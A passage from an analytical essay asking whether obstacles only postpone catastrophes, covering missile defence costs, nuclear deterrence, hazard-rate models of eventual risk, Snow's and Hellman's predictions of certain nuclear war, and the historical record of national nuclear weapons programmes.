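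Nobody could intercept the V-2 missile, but it carried only about a ton of explosive, too little to destroy a city. Titmuss counts 1,054 that came down on British soil in seven months, about half of them in the London region. They killed many people and wrecked many houses, but London continued to function, and the attacks ended when Allied troops occupied the launching sites. In contrast, propeller-driven bombers destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 because they carried atomic bombs.

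If uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, people might now cite the bomber as a clear case of exaggerated fear. The objection does not refute the claim that a blocked route often has a replacement, since one appeared here. But the replacement depended on a fact about nuclear physics that nobody knew in 1932, and no amount of further work on aircraft would have supplied it.

### Defences against missiles in 2026

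The Soviet Union first tested an intercontinental missile in 1957, so defenders have now had almost seventy years to find an answer to it.

The main American defence against such missiles is the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system. It launches interceptors from silos in Alaska and California, and each releases a device meant to collide with a warhead in space. CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System* dates the first successful intercept to a 1999 test, but data from the test range guided the interceptor. The system later failed three tests in a row. Congress demanded a plan to correct the problems, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that government auditors found the Pentagon's response not detailed enough to evaluate.

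Results then improved. Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat* reported in 2017 that the system had hit an intercontinental-class target for the first time. Wasserbly's *US Ground-based Midcourse Defense missiles score first salvo intercept, MDA says* reports that in 2019 the system fired two interceptors at one such target and hit it. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, reports that a separate system on Guam intercepted a medium-range target in the 2025 fiscal year, but it keeps its fuller assessment secret.

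These tests show that an interceptor can hit a long-range missile under test conditions, but not that a defence could stop hundreds of missiles at once, each perhaps carrying several warheads and decoys.

President Trump ordered a much more ambitious system, now called Golden Dome, in January 2025. MeriTalk's *Sen King*, a report on a Senate hearing of 29 September 2026, gives the Pentagon's cost estimate as $185 billion, up from $175 billion. The expected completion date has slipped by seven years to 2035, so difficulty affects defences too.

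The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system broadly matching the president's order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years. Most of this would go to interceptors in orbit. According to Washington Technology's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* (2026), about $730 billion would buy enough of them to destroy only about ten incoming ballistic missiles. That is about $73 billion per missile, and an attacker can build another missile for a tiny fraction of this.

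The two estimates describe different systems. The general in charge said the budget office was not costing what his programme was building, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Pushes Back on CBO's Trillion-Dollar Golden Dome Estimate*. A budget office official agreed at the September hearing that the office had not estimated the Pentagon's design, most of which is secret. The general also said he will not deploy interceptors in orbit unless they prove affordable, as UNN's *Trump's "Golden Dome" Could Become a Trillion-Dollar Bet on Technologies* reports. A cheaper system is therefore possible, but it might well do less.

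For now, a large nuclear missile force would get through, and even the $1.2 trillion version of Golden Dome would not restore the position of 1940. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* quotes the budget office's judgement that it would not be "an impenetrable shield" or fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack. The office added that the strategic effects were unclear because they would depend on how an adversary saw and responded to the defence. An adversary who believed the defence would work might build more missiles.

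### Capability, use and collapse

The maxim combines at least three predictions: that air forces would become able to destroy cities, that governments would do so, and that the attacked societies would collapse. The evidence for them differs a great deal.

The commenter was right about the first prediction, which came true within thirteen years of Baldwin's speech. Ordinary bombers fulfilled it before the atomic bomb existed, although this took hundreds of aircraft and favourable conditions. British raids on Hamburg in July 1943 started a firestorm and killed roughly 40,000 people. An American raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed perhaps 100,000. The nuclear warhead then allowed a single aircraft to destroy a city, and the missile made the attack much harder to stop.

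The record on use is mixed. Baldwin had warned that the "stern test of war will break down all conventions", and early limits on bombing civilians did break down in the Second World War. The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, three weeks after the first test, and another on Nagasaki on 9 August. Estimates of deaths in the two cities by the end of that year run from about 110,000 to 210,000. But in the eighty-one years from then to October 2026, no state has used a nuclear weapon in war again, although nuclear-armed states have fought many wars.

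Gas is an earlier example of restraint, and a surprising one if Baldwin's reasoning was right. He pointed out that countries on the Continent were training civilians to survive gas attacks although twenty-eight states had signed a protocol against gas in 1925, and that Britain had condemned gas in the First World War and then soon used it. Yet in the Second World War, Britain and Germany did not drop gas on each other's cities, despite having large stocks. In December 1943 a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari hit an American ship carrying mustard gas bombs, which the Allies had brought in case they needed to retaliate. The gas killed and injured people in the harbour, but neither side began a gas war.

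The 1925 protocol alone probably does not explain this. Italy had accepted it but still used gas from the air in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used gas in China. Neither Ethiopia nor China could respond with gas, which fits the commenter's explanation, fear of retaliation. Military doubts about how useful gas would be may also have mattered.

Fear of retaliation is also the usual explanation for why nuclear-armed states have not attacked each other with nuclear weapons. An attacker who can't destroy all of the other side's weapons in a first strike must expect to lose cities in return. Baldwin's "only defence is in offence" thus became a policy for preventing war, though he had thought that unlikely. Fear produced more weapons, as he expected, but it may also have kept governments from using them.

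Fear of direct retaliation does not explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea or Vietnam, however, since neither North Korea nor North Vietnam had any. Both had the nuclear-armed Soviet Union as an ally, so fear of a wider war could still explain part of this restraint. Other possible reasons are moral revulsion, the effect on American allies, and a shortage of suitable targets. Luck may also have helped prevent nuclear war, especially in crises such as the one over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. It is hard to know how much each factor mattered, because we cannot observe how the Cold War would have gone without it.

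None of these reasons is a technical difficulty. The missiles worked and governments chose not to fire them, so the existence of a weapon does not imply its use. Deterrence restrains use without ending the danger, because it requires each side to keep its weapons ready. A small yearly chance of failure could still add up over a long period.

The Second World War gave little support to the third prediction, collapse. Britain had prepared for mass panic. In December 1937 the authorities began discussing a police request for 17,000 regular troops to control the flight from London and prevent panic at stations. According to a review of Titmuss's book *Problems of Social Policy*, he instead found no dramatic increase in mental illness, fewer suicides, and less than half as much drunkenness. German cities suffered far worse bombing, but most of their people kept working until Allied armies arrived.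 Japanese society survived the country's surrender, which came within a week of the second atomic bomb and the Soviet Union's entry into the war. Historians still argue about which of the two mattered more.

This is good evidence about conventional bombing and isolated atomic attacks, but poor evidence about a large nuclear war. Hamburg recovered over several months with help from places the bombers had not destroyed, and Hiroshima also received outside help. Hundreds of warheads in one day could destroy the places that would send such help. Nobody has observed an attack like that, so estimates of its effects depend on models, as the estimates of the 1930s did.

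These models' death tolls may be too high or too low. British officials in 1937 predicted ten times too many deaths, partly because they applied a figure from one war to a very different one. Using their error as a reason to divide the models' death tolls by ten would be a similar mistake.

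## When delay leaves the eventual probability unchanged

Nuclear deterrence has lasted for decades, but many people have argued that it must fail eventually, because even a small yearly chance of failure adds up. If they are right, anything that makes nuclear war less likely in a given year only postpones it. Whether they are right depends on how that yearly chance changes over the long run and on whether the world can escape the danger of nuclear war before deterrence fails.

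### A constant hazard rate and no exit

Suppose that a catastrophe has the same hazard rate $h$ every year and that nothing can end the danger. If $h$ is 2 per cent, the chance of getting through one year is 98 per cent, and the chance of getting through $T$ years is $0.98^T$. It is more convenient to spread the danger evenly within each year, which turns this chance into $e^{-hT}$. For small hazard rates the two methods give nearly the same answer (82 per cent over ten years in this case). The probability of a catastrophe by year $T$ is then

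$$1 - e^{-hT}.$$

At a hazard rate of 2 per cent a year, the probability reaches one half after 35 years and 86 per cent after a century. If friction cuts the rate to 0.5 per cent, the probability takes 139 years to reach one half and is 39 per cent after a century. But $e^{-hT}$ shrinks towards zero at either rate as $T$ grows, so the eventual probability is 100 per cent in both cases. The reply is right in this case, because friction changes only when the catastrophe happens.

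Martin Hellman, a Stanford electrical engineer who co-invented public-key cryptography, made the same point about nuclear war. In *Nuclear War*, he imagined somebody who plays Russian roulette once a day. The player can expect to last about six days with a six-chambered revolver and a hundred times as long with 600 chambers, although even then there is a 5 per cent chance of dying in the first month. Anyone who keeps playing with the extra chambers has "merely delayed" their death.

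Delay can still matter a great deal to the people alive during it, even if the eventual probability is the same. Over an 80-year life, cutting the annual hazard rate from 2 to 0.5 per cent lowers the chance of living to see the catastrophe from 80 to 33 per cent. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today therefore has a strong reason to prefer the lower rate.

### A race between the catastrophe and an exit

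Now suppose that an exit is possible. Let $s$ be the chance per year that it arrives, given that neither it nor the catastrophe has come yet. The chance that neither has come by time $t$ is $e^{-(h+s)t}$, and the chance that the catastrophe comes in the next short interval $dt$ is $h\,dt$. Adding up these chances over all future times gives the eventual probability:

$$\int_0^\infty h\,e^{-(h+s)t}\,dt = \frac{h}{h+s}.$$

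If $h$ is 2 per cent and $s$ is 1 per cent, the catastrophe is twice as likely as the exit to come first, so its eventual probability is 67 per cent. The effect of friction depends on which of the two it slows. In this table, slowing either one means dividing its yearly rate by four.

| What friction slows | Hazard rate | Exit rate | Average wait until one of them comes | Eventual probability of catastrophe |
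|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 1% | 33 years | 67% |
| Only the danger | 0.5% | 1% | 67 years | 33% |
| The danger and the exit | 0.5% | 0.25% | 133 years | 67% |
| Only the exit | 2% | 0.25% | 44 years | 89% |

When friction slows the danger and the exit equally, everything takes four times as long but the eventual probability does not change. This relaxes the reply's third premise, that nothing ends the danger first. Even when an exit is quite likely, friction can still merely delay the catastrophe if it slows the exit as much as the danger. For instance, a general shortage of engineers might slow work on a weapon and on the defence against it by about the same factor.

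Many obstacles slow the catastrophe and the exit from danger by different amounts. A shortage of uranium slows people trying to build bombs but does little to slow diplomats negotiating a ban. Other obstacles mainly slow the exit, as when a missile defence falls years behind schedule while the missiles it should stop are ready to fire. The catastrophe then becomes more likely, a possibility that neither side of the 2013 exchange considered.

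As in the earlier example of the ban, friction can also postpone the start of the danger and so leave more time for an exit. If a weapon arrives fifty years late and the yearly rates are again 2 per cent for the danger and 1 per cent for a ban, there is a 61 per cent chance that no ban comes during the delay. The eventual probability falls to

$$0.61 \times 0.67 \approx 0.40.$$

But governments might refuse to negotiate seriously about a weapon that doesn't exist yet. If a ban can come only after the weapon does, fifty years of delay leave the eventual probability at 67 per cent. So anyone who expects delay to help has to explain what people could do during it that they couldn't do just as well afterwards.

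### A danger that fades

A danger can also fade gradually without ever quite ending. Operators might improve their safeguards every year, for example, so that accidents become rarer but never impossible. Suppose that the hazard rate starts at $h_0$ and shrinks by a constant proportion, so that after $t$ years it is $h_0e^{-rt}$. All the future hazard then adds up to $h_0/r$, and the eventual probability is

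$$1 - e^{-h_0/r}.$$

If $h_0$ and $r$ are both 2 per cent, the eventual probability of catastrophe is 63 per cent. There is a 37 per cent chance that it never happens, even though the hazard rate never reaches zero and is still about 0.04 per cent a year after two centuries.

The effect of a late start depends on why the danger fades. Suppose again that the technology arrives fifty years late. If the hazard rate would have declined over those years anyway, perhaps because medicine was improving for unrelated reasons, the technology begins at a hazard rate of about 0.7 per cent instead of 2 per cent. The eventual probability is then

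$$1 - e^{-e^{-1}} \approx 0.31,$$

about half of what it was. If people can make the technology safer only by using it and learning from its failures, the decline starts fifty years late as well, and the eventual probability stays at 63 per cent.

A general rule covers all these cases. Let $H$ be the sum of the hazard over all future time. The eventual probability is

$$1 - e^{-H}.$$

The catastrophe is certain to happen eventually only if the yearly hazards add up to infinity, unless it is certain to strike in some particular year. The sum is infinite if the hazard always stays above some fixed positive level, however low. If the hazard falls towards zero, the sum may be finite or infinite, depending on how quickly the hazard falls.

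Two dangers that both start at 2 per cent a year can have different eventual probabilities. Suppose the first has a hazard rate of $0.02/(1+t/50)$ after $t$ years, which falls to 0.67 per cent after a century, and the second has a hazard rate of $0.02/(1+t/50)^2$, which falls to 0.22 per cent. The first danger's cumulative hazard grows without limit, so the catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. The second's approaches 1, so the eventual probability is 63 per cent. If neither catastrophe had happened after a century, an observer could hardly tell from that fact alone which danger they faced. A claim that a catastrophe is certain in the long run therefore depends on an assumption about the distant future that no record of the past can establish.

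### State risk and transition risk

The effect of delay also depends on whether the danger comes from being in a situation or from passing between situations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the first a state risk, which accumulates for as long as the situation lasts. He calls the second a transition risk, which is incurred once, however long the transition takes.

Keeping nuclear missiles ready to fire is a state risk. So is cooling the planet by spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere, since a war or pandemic could interrupt the spraying and make temperatures jump. If such a situation carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, the total risk is 18 per cent over 20 years and 33 per cent over 40. If switching on an untested machine carries a transition risk of 18 per cent, that risk is the same whether the preparations take 20 years or 40.

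*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) builds an economic model of state risk in which technological progress moves society from one situation to the next. The catastrophe in the model is human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. The hazard rate depends on the overall level of technology, $A$, which includes both dangerous and protective knowledge. Trammell and Aschenbrenner presented the model at the American Economic Association's annual meeting in January 2025, and their slides give the examples of knowing how to make nuclear weapons or deter their use, and how to make viruses or vaccines.

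Society passes through each level once, and $v$ is the speed at which it does so. The total hazard is

$$H = \int \frac{h(A)}{v(A)}\,dA.$$

Each level contributes its yearly hazard multiplied by the time society spends there. If progress is half as fast, society spends twice as long at every level, including the dangerous ones. Slower progress therefore makes the catastrophe more likely, unless it was already certain. With faster progress, society reaches a more dangerous level sooner but also leaves it sooner. People living through faster progress might well think it makes the catastrophe more likely, because they would see the hazard rate rise when they reached that level.

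In this model, the worst case is that progress stops, because the hazard rate then stays at the same positive level forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its 1924 condition. The hazard rate might be much lower than it is today, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again. If this happened often enough, one of the repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

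A reader who commented on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an earlier version of the model, found this implausible, expecting the hazard rate to drop nearly to zero if growth stopped for a thousand years, because nobody would be inventing dangerous technologies. Both views can be right about different dangers. Existing nuclear weapons would stay dangerous if invention stopped, but a virus that nobody had learned to make would not become a threat.

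In the later model, the hazard rate depends on the speed of progress as well as its level. In a simple version, the yearly hazard is proportional to $v^\zeta$, where $v$ is the speed and $\zeta$ measures how sharply the danger rises with it. Because faster progress also shortens the time spent at each level, the total hazard from a given stretch of progress is proportional to $v^{\zeta-1}$. Suppose a stretch carries an 18 per cent risk at the original speed, and friction halves that speed.

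| $\zeta$ | What the danger depends on | Risk at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the level of technology | 33% |
| 1 | The number of new steps, however quickly they come | 18% |
| 2 | How closely the steps are crowded together | 10% |

In the middle row, each new technology carries a one-time risk, so the total risk depends only on how many technologies are developed. The economist Charles Jones has used models of this kind. In such a model, slower progress only delays the risk, as the 2013 commenter would have expected. An obstacle that builders eventually get past may therefore leave the eventual probability of catastrophe unchanged. If the obstacle makes them give up, the probability falls, because society avoids the risk from the remaining technologies.

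Slower progress helps in the bottom row, which seems plausible if people need time to understand one new technology before the next arrives. Most real dangers probably combine different kinds of risk. For example, the first nuclear test carried a transition risk, and the arsenals that followed carry a state risk.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the hazard rate may eventually fall because safety is a luxury. As people become richer, additional consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so a government that weighs consumption against survival will give up more consumption for safety. The hazard rate may then rise at first and fall later, even if each new technology is dangerous. But survival is possible only if the value of extra consumption declines quickly enough. In the borderline case, the hazard rate falls roughly in proportion to $1/t$, which is too slow to stop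 catastrophe from being certain.

In one illustrative run of the model, the current hazard rate is about 0.1 per cent a year and humanity has a 65 per cent chance of avoiding a catastrophe of its own making. Jumping ahead by ten years of progress raises this chance by about 0.7 percentage points, which is a small gain but a worthwhile one when everyone's survival is at stake.

The conclusion can also reverse if safety improves with time rather than with technology. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample, the hazard rate is the level of technology multiplied by $(1+t)^{-2}$, a factor that falls over time however fast technology advances. If technology grows as $(1+t)^{0.5}$, the hazards add up to 2 over all time, and the eventual probability of catastrophe is 86 per cent. If it grows as $(1+t)^{1.5}$, the sum is infinite and the catastrophe is certain. Delay helps here because safety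 improves in the meantime, as medicine did in the earlier example.

The model's results are about the speed of progress as a whole. In the race described above, a general slowdown can have the same effect as slowing only the exit, because existing weapons stay as dangerous as before while the remedies arrive late. An obstacle to one weapon is more like slowing only the danger. Most of the friction discussed in arguments about bombers or bombs is of this second kind, so the model gives little reason to think it is harmful. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that slowing one dangerous technology while supporting a protective one may reduce risk more than changing the speed of all progress.

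Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that governments choose a sensible balance between consumption and safety, but acknowledge that other researchers think actual policy is far from that balance. In the December 2025 version of the paper, they conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. This is more cautious than claiming that faster growth is always safer, since acceleration beyond some rate may add to the risk.

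### Is nuclear war certain in the long run?

The British novelist and former government scientist C. P. Snow made one of the best-known predictions of this kind in 1960. In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, he argued that disaster was certain unless countries restricted nuclear weapons, beginning with an agreement to stop tests. Without an agreement, he expected the arms race to accelerate and China and several other states to have stocks of bombs within six years. He predicted that some of the bombs would go off within ten years at most.

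Snow appealed to statistics. If enough states make enough weapons, he argued, some will explode through accident, folly or madness, and it does not matter which. This is reasonable as a claim about the long run, if the number of weapons stays high and nobody makes them much safer. But the long-run argument gives no date. For a 95 per cent chance of an explosion within ten years, the hazard rate would have to be

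$$\frac{\ln 20}{10} \approx 0.30,$$

or 30 per cent a year. Nothing in the statistics of rare events supplies that figure, so Snow needed a separate reason to think the danger was so high.

Events did not test his prediction cleanly. China exploded a bomb in 1964, but the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had agreed in 1963 to stop all nuclear tests except those underground. Since then nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war, and no nuclear weapon has gone off by accident. It is hard to defend Snow by saying that the partial ban was enough to avoid his second alternative, because the arms race went on and both superpowers built many thousands more weapons. Snow also predicted only that some bombs would go off, so a single accidental explosion would have made him right without destroying a country.

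Nye (2022), in *Is Nuclear War Inevitable?*, credits Snow with calling nuclear war a "mathematical certainty". That phrase does not appear in Snow's address, which refers to "the certainty of statistical truth". Hellman did use the phrase, and offered a proof.

*On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War*, a 1985 article by Hellman, describes the world as being in one of two states, armed defence or global war. Before nuclear weapons, the world could move in both directions, entering global war in 1914 and 1939 and leaving it in 1918 and 1945. Hellman thought people should now assume that a global war would end civilisation, leaving no way back. He concluded that if every year brings some chance of global war, and the world cannot return from it, then global war must eventually happen.

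This proof works for a constant hazard rate, and for any rate that always stays above some fixed positive level. Hellman was mistaken to write that the chance only has to stay above zero, and that it makes no difference whether it varies with time. Suppose that the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent this year and halves every year. It never reaches zero, but the chances for all years add up to only 2 per cent, so the eventual probability is about 2 per cent. Nye's article also states, correctly, that halving the risk every year would never bring it to zero, but that does not make war inevitable.

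Hellman's remedy was to add a third state, a "world beyond war", from which nobody would go back to armed defence or global war. With this exit in the model, the eventual probability of nuclear war is $h/(h+s)$, not 100 per cent, where $h$ is the hazard rate and $s$ is the rate of reaching the exit. His conclusion that a lower-risk strategy would not save anyone in the long run then no longer follows, because safer deterrence gives people more time to replace deterrence. If the world beyond war has a 1 per cent chance of arriving each year, cutting the hazard rate from 1 per cent to 0.25 per cent lowers the eventual probability of nuclear war from 50 to 20 per cent.

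Hellman might answer that safer deterrence would make people complacent, and they would stop working for anything better. If complacency cut the chance of an exit by the same factor of four, the eventual probability of catastrophe would return to 50 per cent. But that is a political argument, which his proof does not include.

Hellman's later work is more careful. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (2020), written for an official American study of nuclear risk, he estimated the hazard rate of a full-scale nuclear war by elimination. He thought 10 per cent a year was almost certainly too high, because the world would then have had less than one chance in 500 of surviving the previous sixty years. He thought 0.1 per cent was too low, because it would mean current policies could continue for about a thousand years before a war. That left about 1 per cent a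 year, or a range from 0.3 to 3 per cent.

The upper limit has some support from history, although McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, believed that the world had simply been lucky. The lower limit depends much more on judgement. Somebody who thinks deterrence is very stable will not find a thousand years absurd. Most of the thousand or so people in Hellman's informal poll agreed with him, but that does not show that this view is wrong.

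Over a century, his range gives the following probabilities of nuclear war.

| Hazard rate | Probability within 100 years |
|---|---|
| 0.3% a year | 26% |
| 1% a year | 63% |
| 3% a year | 95% |

Only the top of the range supports Hellman's earlier statement, in *Nuclear War*, that a century of these risks would make war "virtually inevitable". The lower figures are still alarming. In *Rethinking National Security*, he calculated that even a risk of one in 500 a year adds up over an 80-year life to nearly one in six, the odds in one round of Russian roulette. This argument is about the probability of war within a fixed period, so it requires no assumption about what happens over unlimited time.

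Hellman knew that the hazard rate had not been constant. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, he estimated that the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably carried more than a tenth of all the risk between 1955 and about 2021, although it made up only 0.13 per cent of the time. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022), he compared the danger before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine to pulling the trigger in Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the danger during the war to pulling it once a year. If the gun has a one-in-six chance of firing on each pull, the hazard rate rose from about 1.2 to about 17 per cent a year.

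He nevertheless used a constant rate for the future because nobody can tell when the next crisis will come. This is a sensible simplification for a fixed period. The probability over a century is the same whether a given total hazard is concentrated in a few terrible months or spread evenly. But the claim of certainty requires the average to stay the same for ever, and our ignorance of when crises will come does not show that they will never become rarer.

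Hellman also refused to speak of "the probability of a nuclear war" without a period of time, because he argued that the phrase makes no sense. In his model, which has a constant hazard rate and no exit, the probability without a time limit is always 100 per cent, so there is nothing to estimate. Once an exit or a falling hazard rate is possible, the eventual probability can take any value and the phrase becomes meaningful.

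Nye, a political scientist who had worked on nuclear policy in the American government, objected that comparing the risk of nuclear war to coin-tossing assumes independent probabilities, whereas governments may behave differently after a serious crisis. The Cuban missile crisis frightened both sides, and in 1963 they set up a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow.

This is a good objection to treating each year as another toss of the same coin, but dependence between years doesn't by itself prevent an eventual war. The hazard rate is the chance of war in a given year if none has happened before, so it can already include what governments have learned from earlier crises, and the rule about sums works without independence. Learning makes long-term survival possible only if it keeps lowering the hazard rate quickly enough. If governments become careful after each crisis but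 forget the lesson twenty years later, the hazard rate rises and falls without a lasting decline, and war is still certain unless there is an exit.

A more recent argument is that an exit might not come because dangerous technologies can become locked in. When the atomic bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened everyone. Leading scientists called for international control, but Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time more people recognised the danger, alliances and military plans depended on the weapons, which made them harder to give up. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easiest to control when people know least about the harm it will do.

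Deterrence may also seem worthwhile to each generation. If it makes major wars rarer, people alive now get most of the benefit, while most of the risk falls on other countries and on people not yet born. The next generation then faces the same choice and may make it for the same reasons. At a hazard rate of 0.5 per cent a year, the risk is 12 per cent over a generation of 25 years, which that generation might accept, but 71 per cent over ten generations.

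To reach certainty, the argument must also assume that the hazard rate does not keep falling and that no generation ever breaks the pattern. The assumption about the hazard rate is easy to overlook, because a generation can keep its weapons and still make them safer. If each generation in the example halved the hazard rate it inherited, the eventual probability of nuclear war would be only 22 per cent, even if none gave up its weapons. It is also a strong assumption that no generation ever breaks the pattern. Lock-in is a good reason to think that the yearly chance of breaking it is small, but even a small chance accumulates over time. If that chance is one tenth of the hazard rate, the eventual probability of nuclear war is 91 per cent, and if the two are equal it is 50 per cent.

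## Do persistent builders succeed? Nuclear and biological weapons programmes

Lock-in applies to states that already have nuclear weapons. Most states that have considered building them never did, and their record is a good test of the reply's first premise, that builders persist until they overcome the obstacle.

Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts about thirty-one countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Seventeen launched one, and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. The number that launched a programme is slightly uncertain, since the co-publisher's summary gives sixteen. On either count, about a third of the countries that explored a programme acquired weapons, and at least twice as many stopped before launching one as stopped afterwards.

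Countries that stopped early had not yet met most of the practical obstacles. Some of them probably expected difficulties and decided that the bomb wasn't worth it. But the political scientist Jacques Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), attributes the small number of nuclear states mainly to leaders who avoided a definite decision to build, although many of their countries had long had the necessary industry and skills. For most countries, then, the first premise fails because nobody tried hard enough to count as persisting.

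### The forecast of twenty nuclear powers

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy told reporters that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. *Nuclear weapons* (Davenport, 2018) lists nine, and there are still nine in 2026. South Africa built six bombs but dismantled them around 1990. The world has never had ten nuclear powers at once, except for a few years when Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet weapons on their soil.

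Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, so he qualified his forecast with "unless we are successful". One reason the forecast proved wrong may be that governments believed such warnings and acted on them. They agreed on a partial ban that summer, and in 1968 they opened for signature the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.

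*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that a civilian nuclear power programme gives a country skills and equipment useful for building weapons, but also makes a parallel weapons project easier to detect and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. Much of the pressure against such projects came from people who had feared from the beginning that reactors would spread the bomb, so their fear was partly a "self-defeating prophecy".

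Other forecasters expected ordinary technical progress to spread the bomb. In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that in ten or fifteen years even fairly unindustrialised countries would not find it difficult to make one if their governments supported the work. In 1982 he thought an organisation other than a government might acquire a few nuclear weapons in that decade or the next. Hymans also cites two veterans of the American nuclear programme who claimed in 2009 that any well-industrialised country with enough money and determination could succeed in less than three years. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, took three years and is still the fastest in history.

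A defender of these forecasts could say they were only early. Germany, Japan and South Korea could probably build a bomb if they decided to, and a loss of confidence in American protection might persuade one of them. But that would be a political decision, and although sixty years of better technology have made it easier to carry out, they have not brought it about.

### Why later programmes did worse

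Among the countries that did commit themselves, Hymans found that later projects succeeded less often and more slowly, which is hard to reconcile with steady technical progress. All seven dedicated projects that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began in or after 1970 had succeeded when he wrote, and those took about seventeen years on average. These are the ten later projects, with his dates.

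| Country | Start | Outcome | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | 1970 | Abandoned | 33 |
| South Korea | 1970 | Abandoned | 8 |
| Pakistan | 1972 | Succeeded | 18 |
| South Africa | 1974 | Succeeded | 5 |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | Abandoned | 13 |
| Brazil | 1978 | Abandoned | 12 |
| North Korea | 1980 | Succeeded | 29 |
| Iraq | 1982 | Abandoned | 9 |
| Iran | 1985 | Undecided in 2011 | 26 |
| Syria | 2001 | Abandoned | 6 |

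The average of seventeen years comes from three very different cases, so it is a poor guide to how long another project would take. The difference in success rates is more solid. If the ten successes had fallen at random among the seventeen projects, the chance that all seven early projects would be among them is

$$\binom{10}{7} \Big/ \binom{17}{7} \approx 0.006,$$

or about 0.6 per cent. Researchers disagree about which projects to count. Hymans left out Argentina, for instance, because his own research had convinced him that it never had a weapons project, and he included Syria despite doubts about what its programme was for. He reports that other lists show the same basic trends.

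The six abandoned projects lasted thirteen and a half years on average, nearly twice as long as the early projects needed to succeed. The later builders also knew at least as much at the start as the early ones. Most had run a research reactor for years before they decided to build a bomb, whereas the Americans began when the field was new.

Hymans thinks the main obstacle was management. A bomb project needs large numbers of scientists and engineers to do meticulous work for years, and they do it well when their leaders let experts decide technical questions. The leaders of the first four nuclear powers did this, even Stalin. Many later projects were in countries where a ruler could easily overrule the experts and promote flatterers. In a later article, *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans adds that the more strongly such a ruler wants the bomb, the more likely he is to interfere.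 Determination can therefore make the management worse.

China looks like a counterexample because it was poor, isolated and in political turmoil when it tested its first bomb in 1964, after nine years of work. Hymans gives much of the credit to General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project, valued expertise over political reliability and finished three years ahead of schedule. In 1966 Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, which sent many leading scientists to work on farms. If Nie had been merely competent, China would probably not have had a bomb for another decade.

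Iraq and Libya fit the account more easily. Iraq spent about a billion dollars and produced only tiny amounts of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched. Libya bought plans for a bomb and a complete set of equipment for a large enrichment plant from A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who ran a black-market network. Libya gave up in 2003, and the inspectors who came to remove the equipment found much of it still in its packing crates. In Yugoslavia, President Tito sent young scientists to the best foreign laboratories, where many discovered they could have better careers abroad. Thousands of scientists and engineers left the country, including several on whom his project depended.

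Other explanations for the slowdown emphasise outside pressure. Export controls and inspections made equipment harder to buy and hide, allies could threaten to withdraw their protection, and enemies could drop bombs. Hymans accepts that these pressures matter but doubts that they caused the slowdown. He argues that inspections and export bans were weak until the early 1990s, while projects had been going badly since the 1970s. Neither inspectors nor Western intelligence services knew about Iraq's main project until the end of the 1991 Gulf War. He also rejects poverty as the cause, because the countries that failed were richer per person, on average, than those that succeeded.

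This is a good argument against giving inspections most of the credit, but a weaker one against crediting pressure from allies. South Korea depended on American troops, and in the mid-1970s the United States used that dependence to push its government to stop its weapons programme. Force ended other projects. The Gulf War stopped Iraq's, and Israel bombed Syria's suspected reactor in 2007. But Hymans thinks that Israel's 1981 raid on an unfinished Iraqi reactor that he considers no real threat provoked the weapons project Iraq began the following year. His book draws its evidence from four case studies, as a Carnegie Endowment review (2013) notes, and that is a small number for separating mismanagement from these other causes.

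The explanations are also compatible. Mismanagement makes a project slow, and a slow project is exposed for longer to everything else that could end it, such as sanctions, an air raid, a change of government or a ruler who loses patience. Suppose that something of this kind has a 5 per cent chance of stopping a project in any year. The chances of finishing a seven-year project and a seventeen-year project are then

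$$0.95^{7} \approx 0.70 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.95^{17} \approx 0.42.$$

Neither project meets an obstacle its builders could not overcome. The second is much less likely to succeed only because it needs ten more years.

North Korea was poor and isolated, and its rulers had the kind of power that Hymans blames for mismanagement. But they kept control of the country, no enemy bombed their reactor, and they had a working bomb after 29 years and one failed test. Libya's ruler also stayed in power throughout, and he had oil money, but his project made almost no progress in 33 years. Persistence can therefore rescue some badly run projects, but others are run too badly for it to help.

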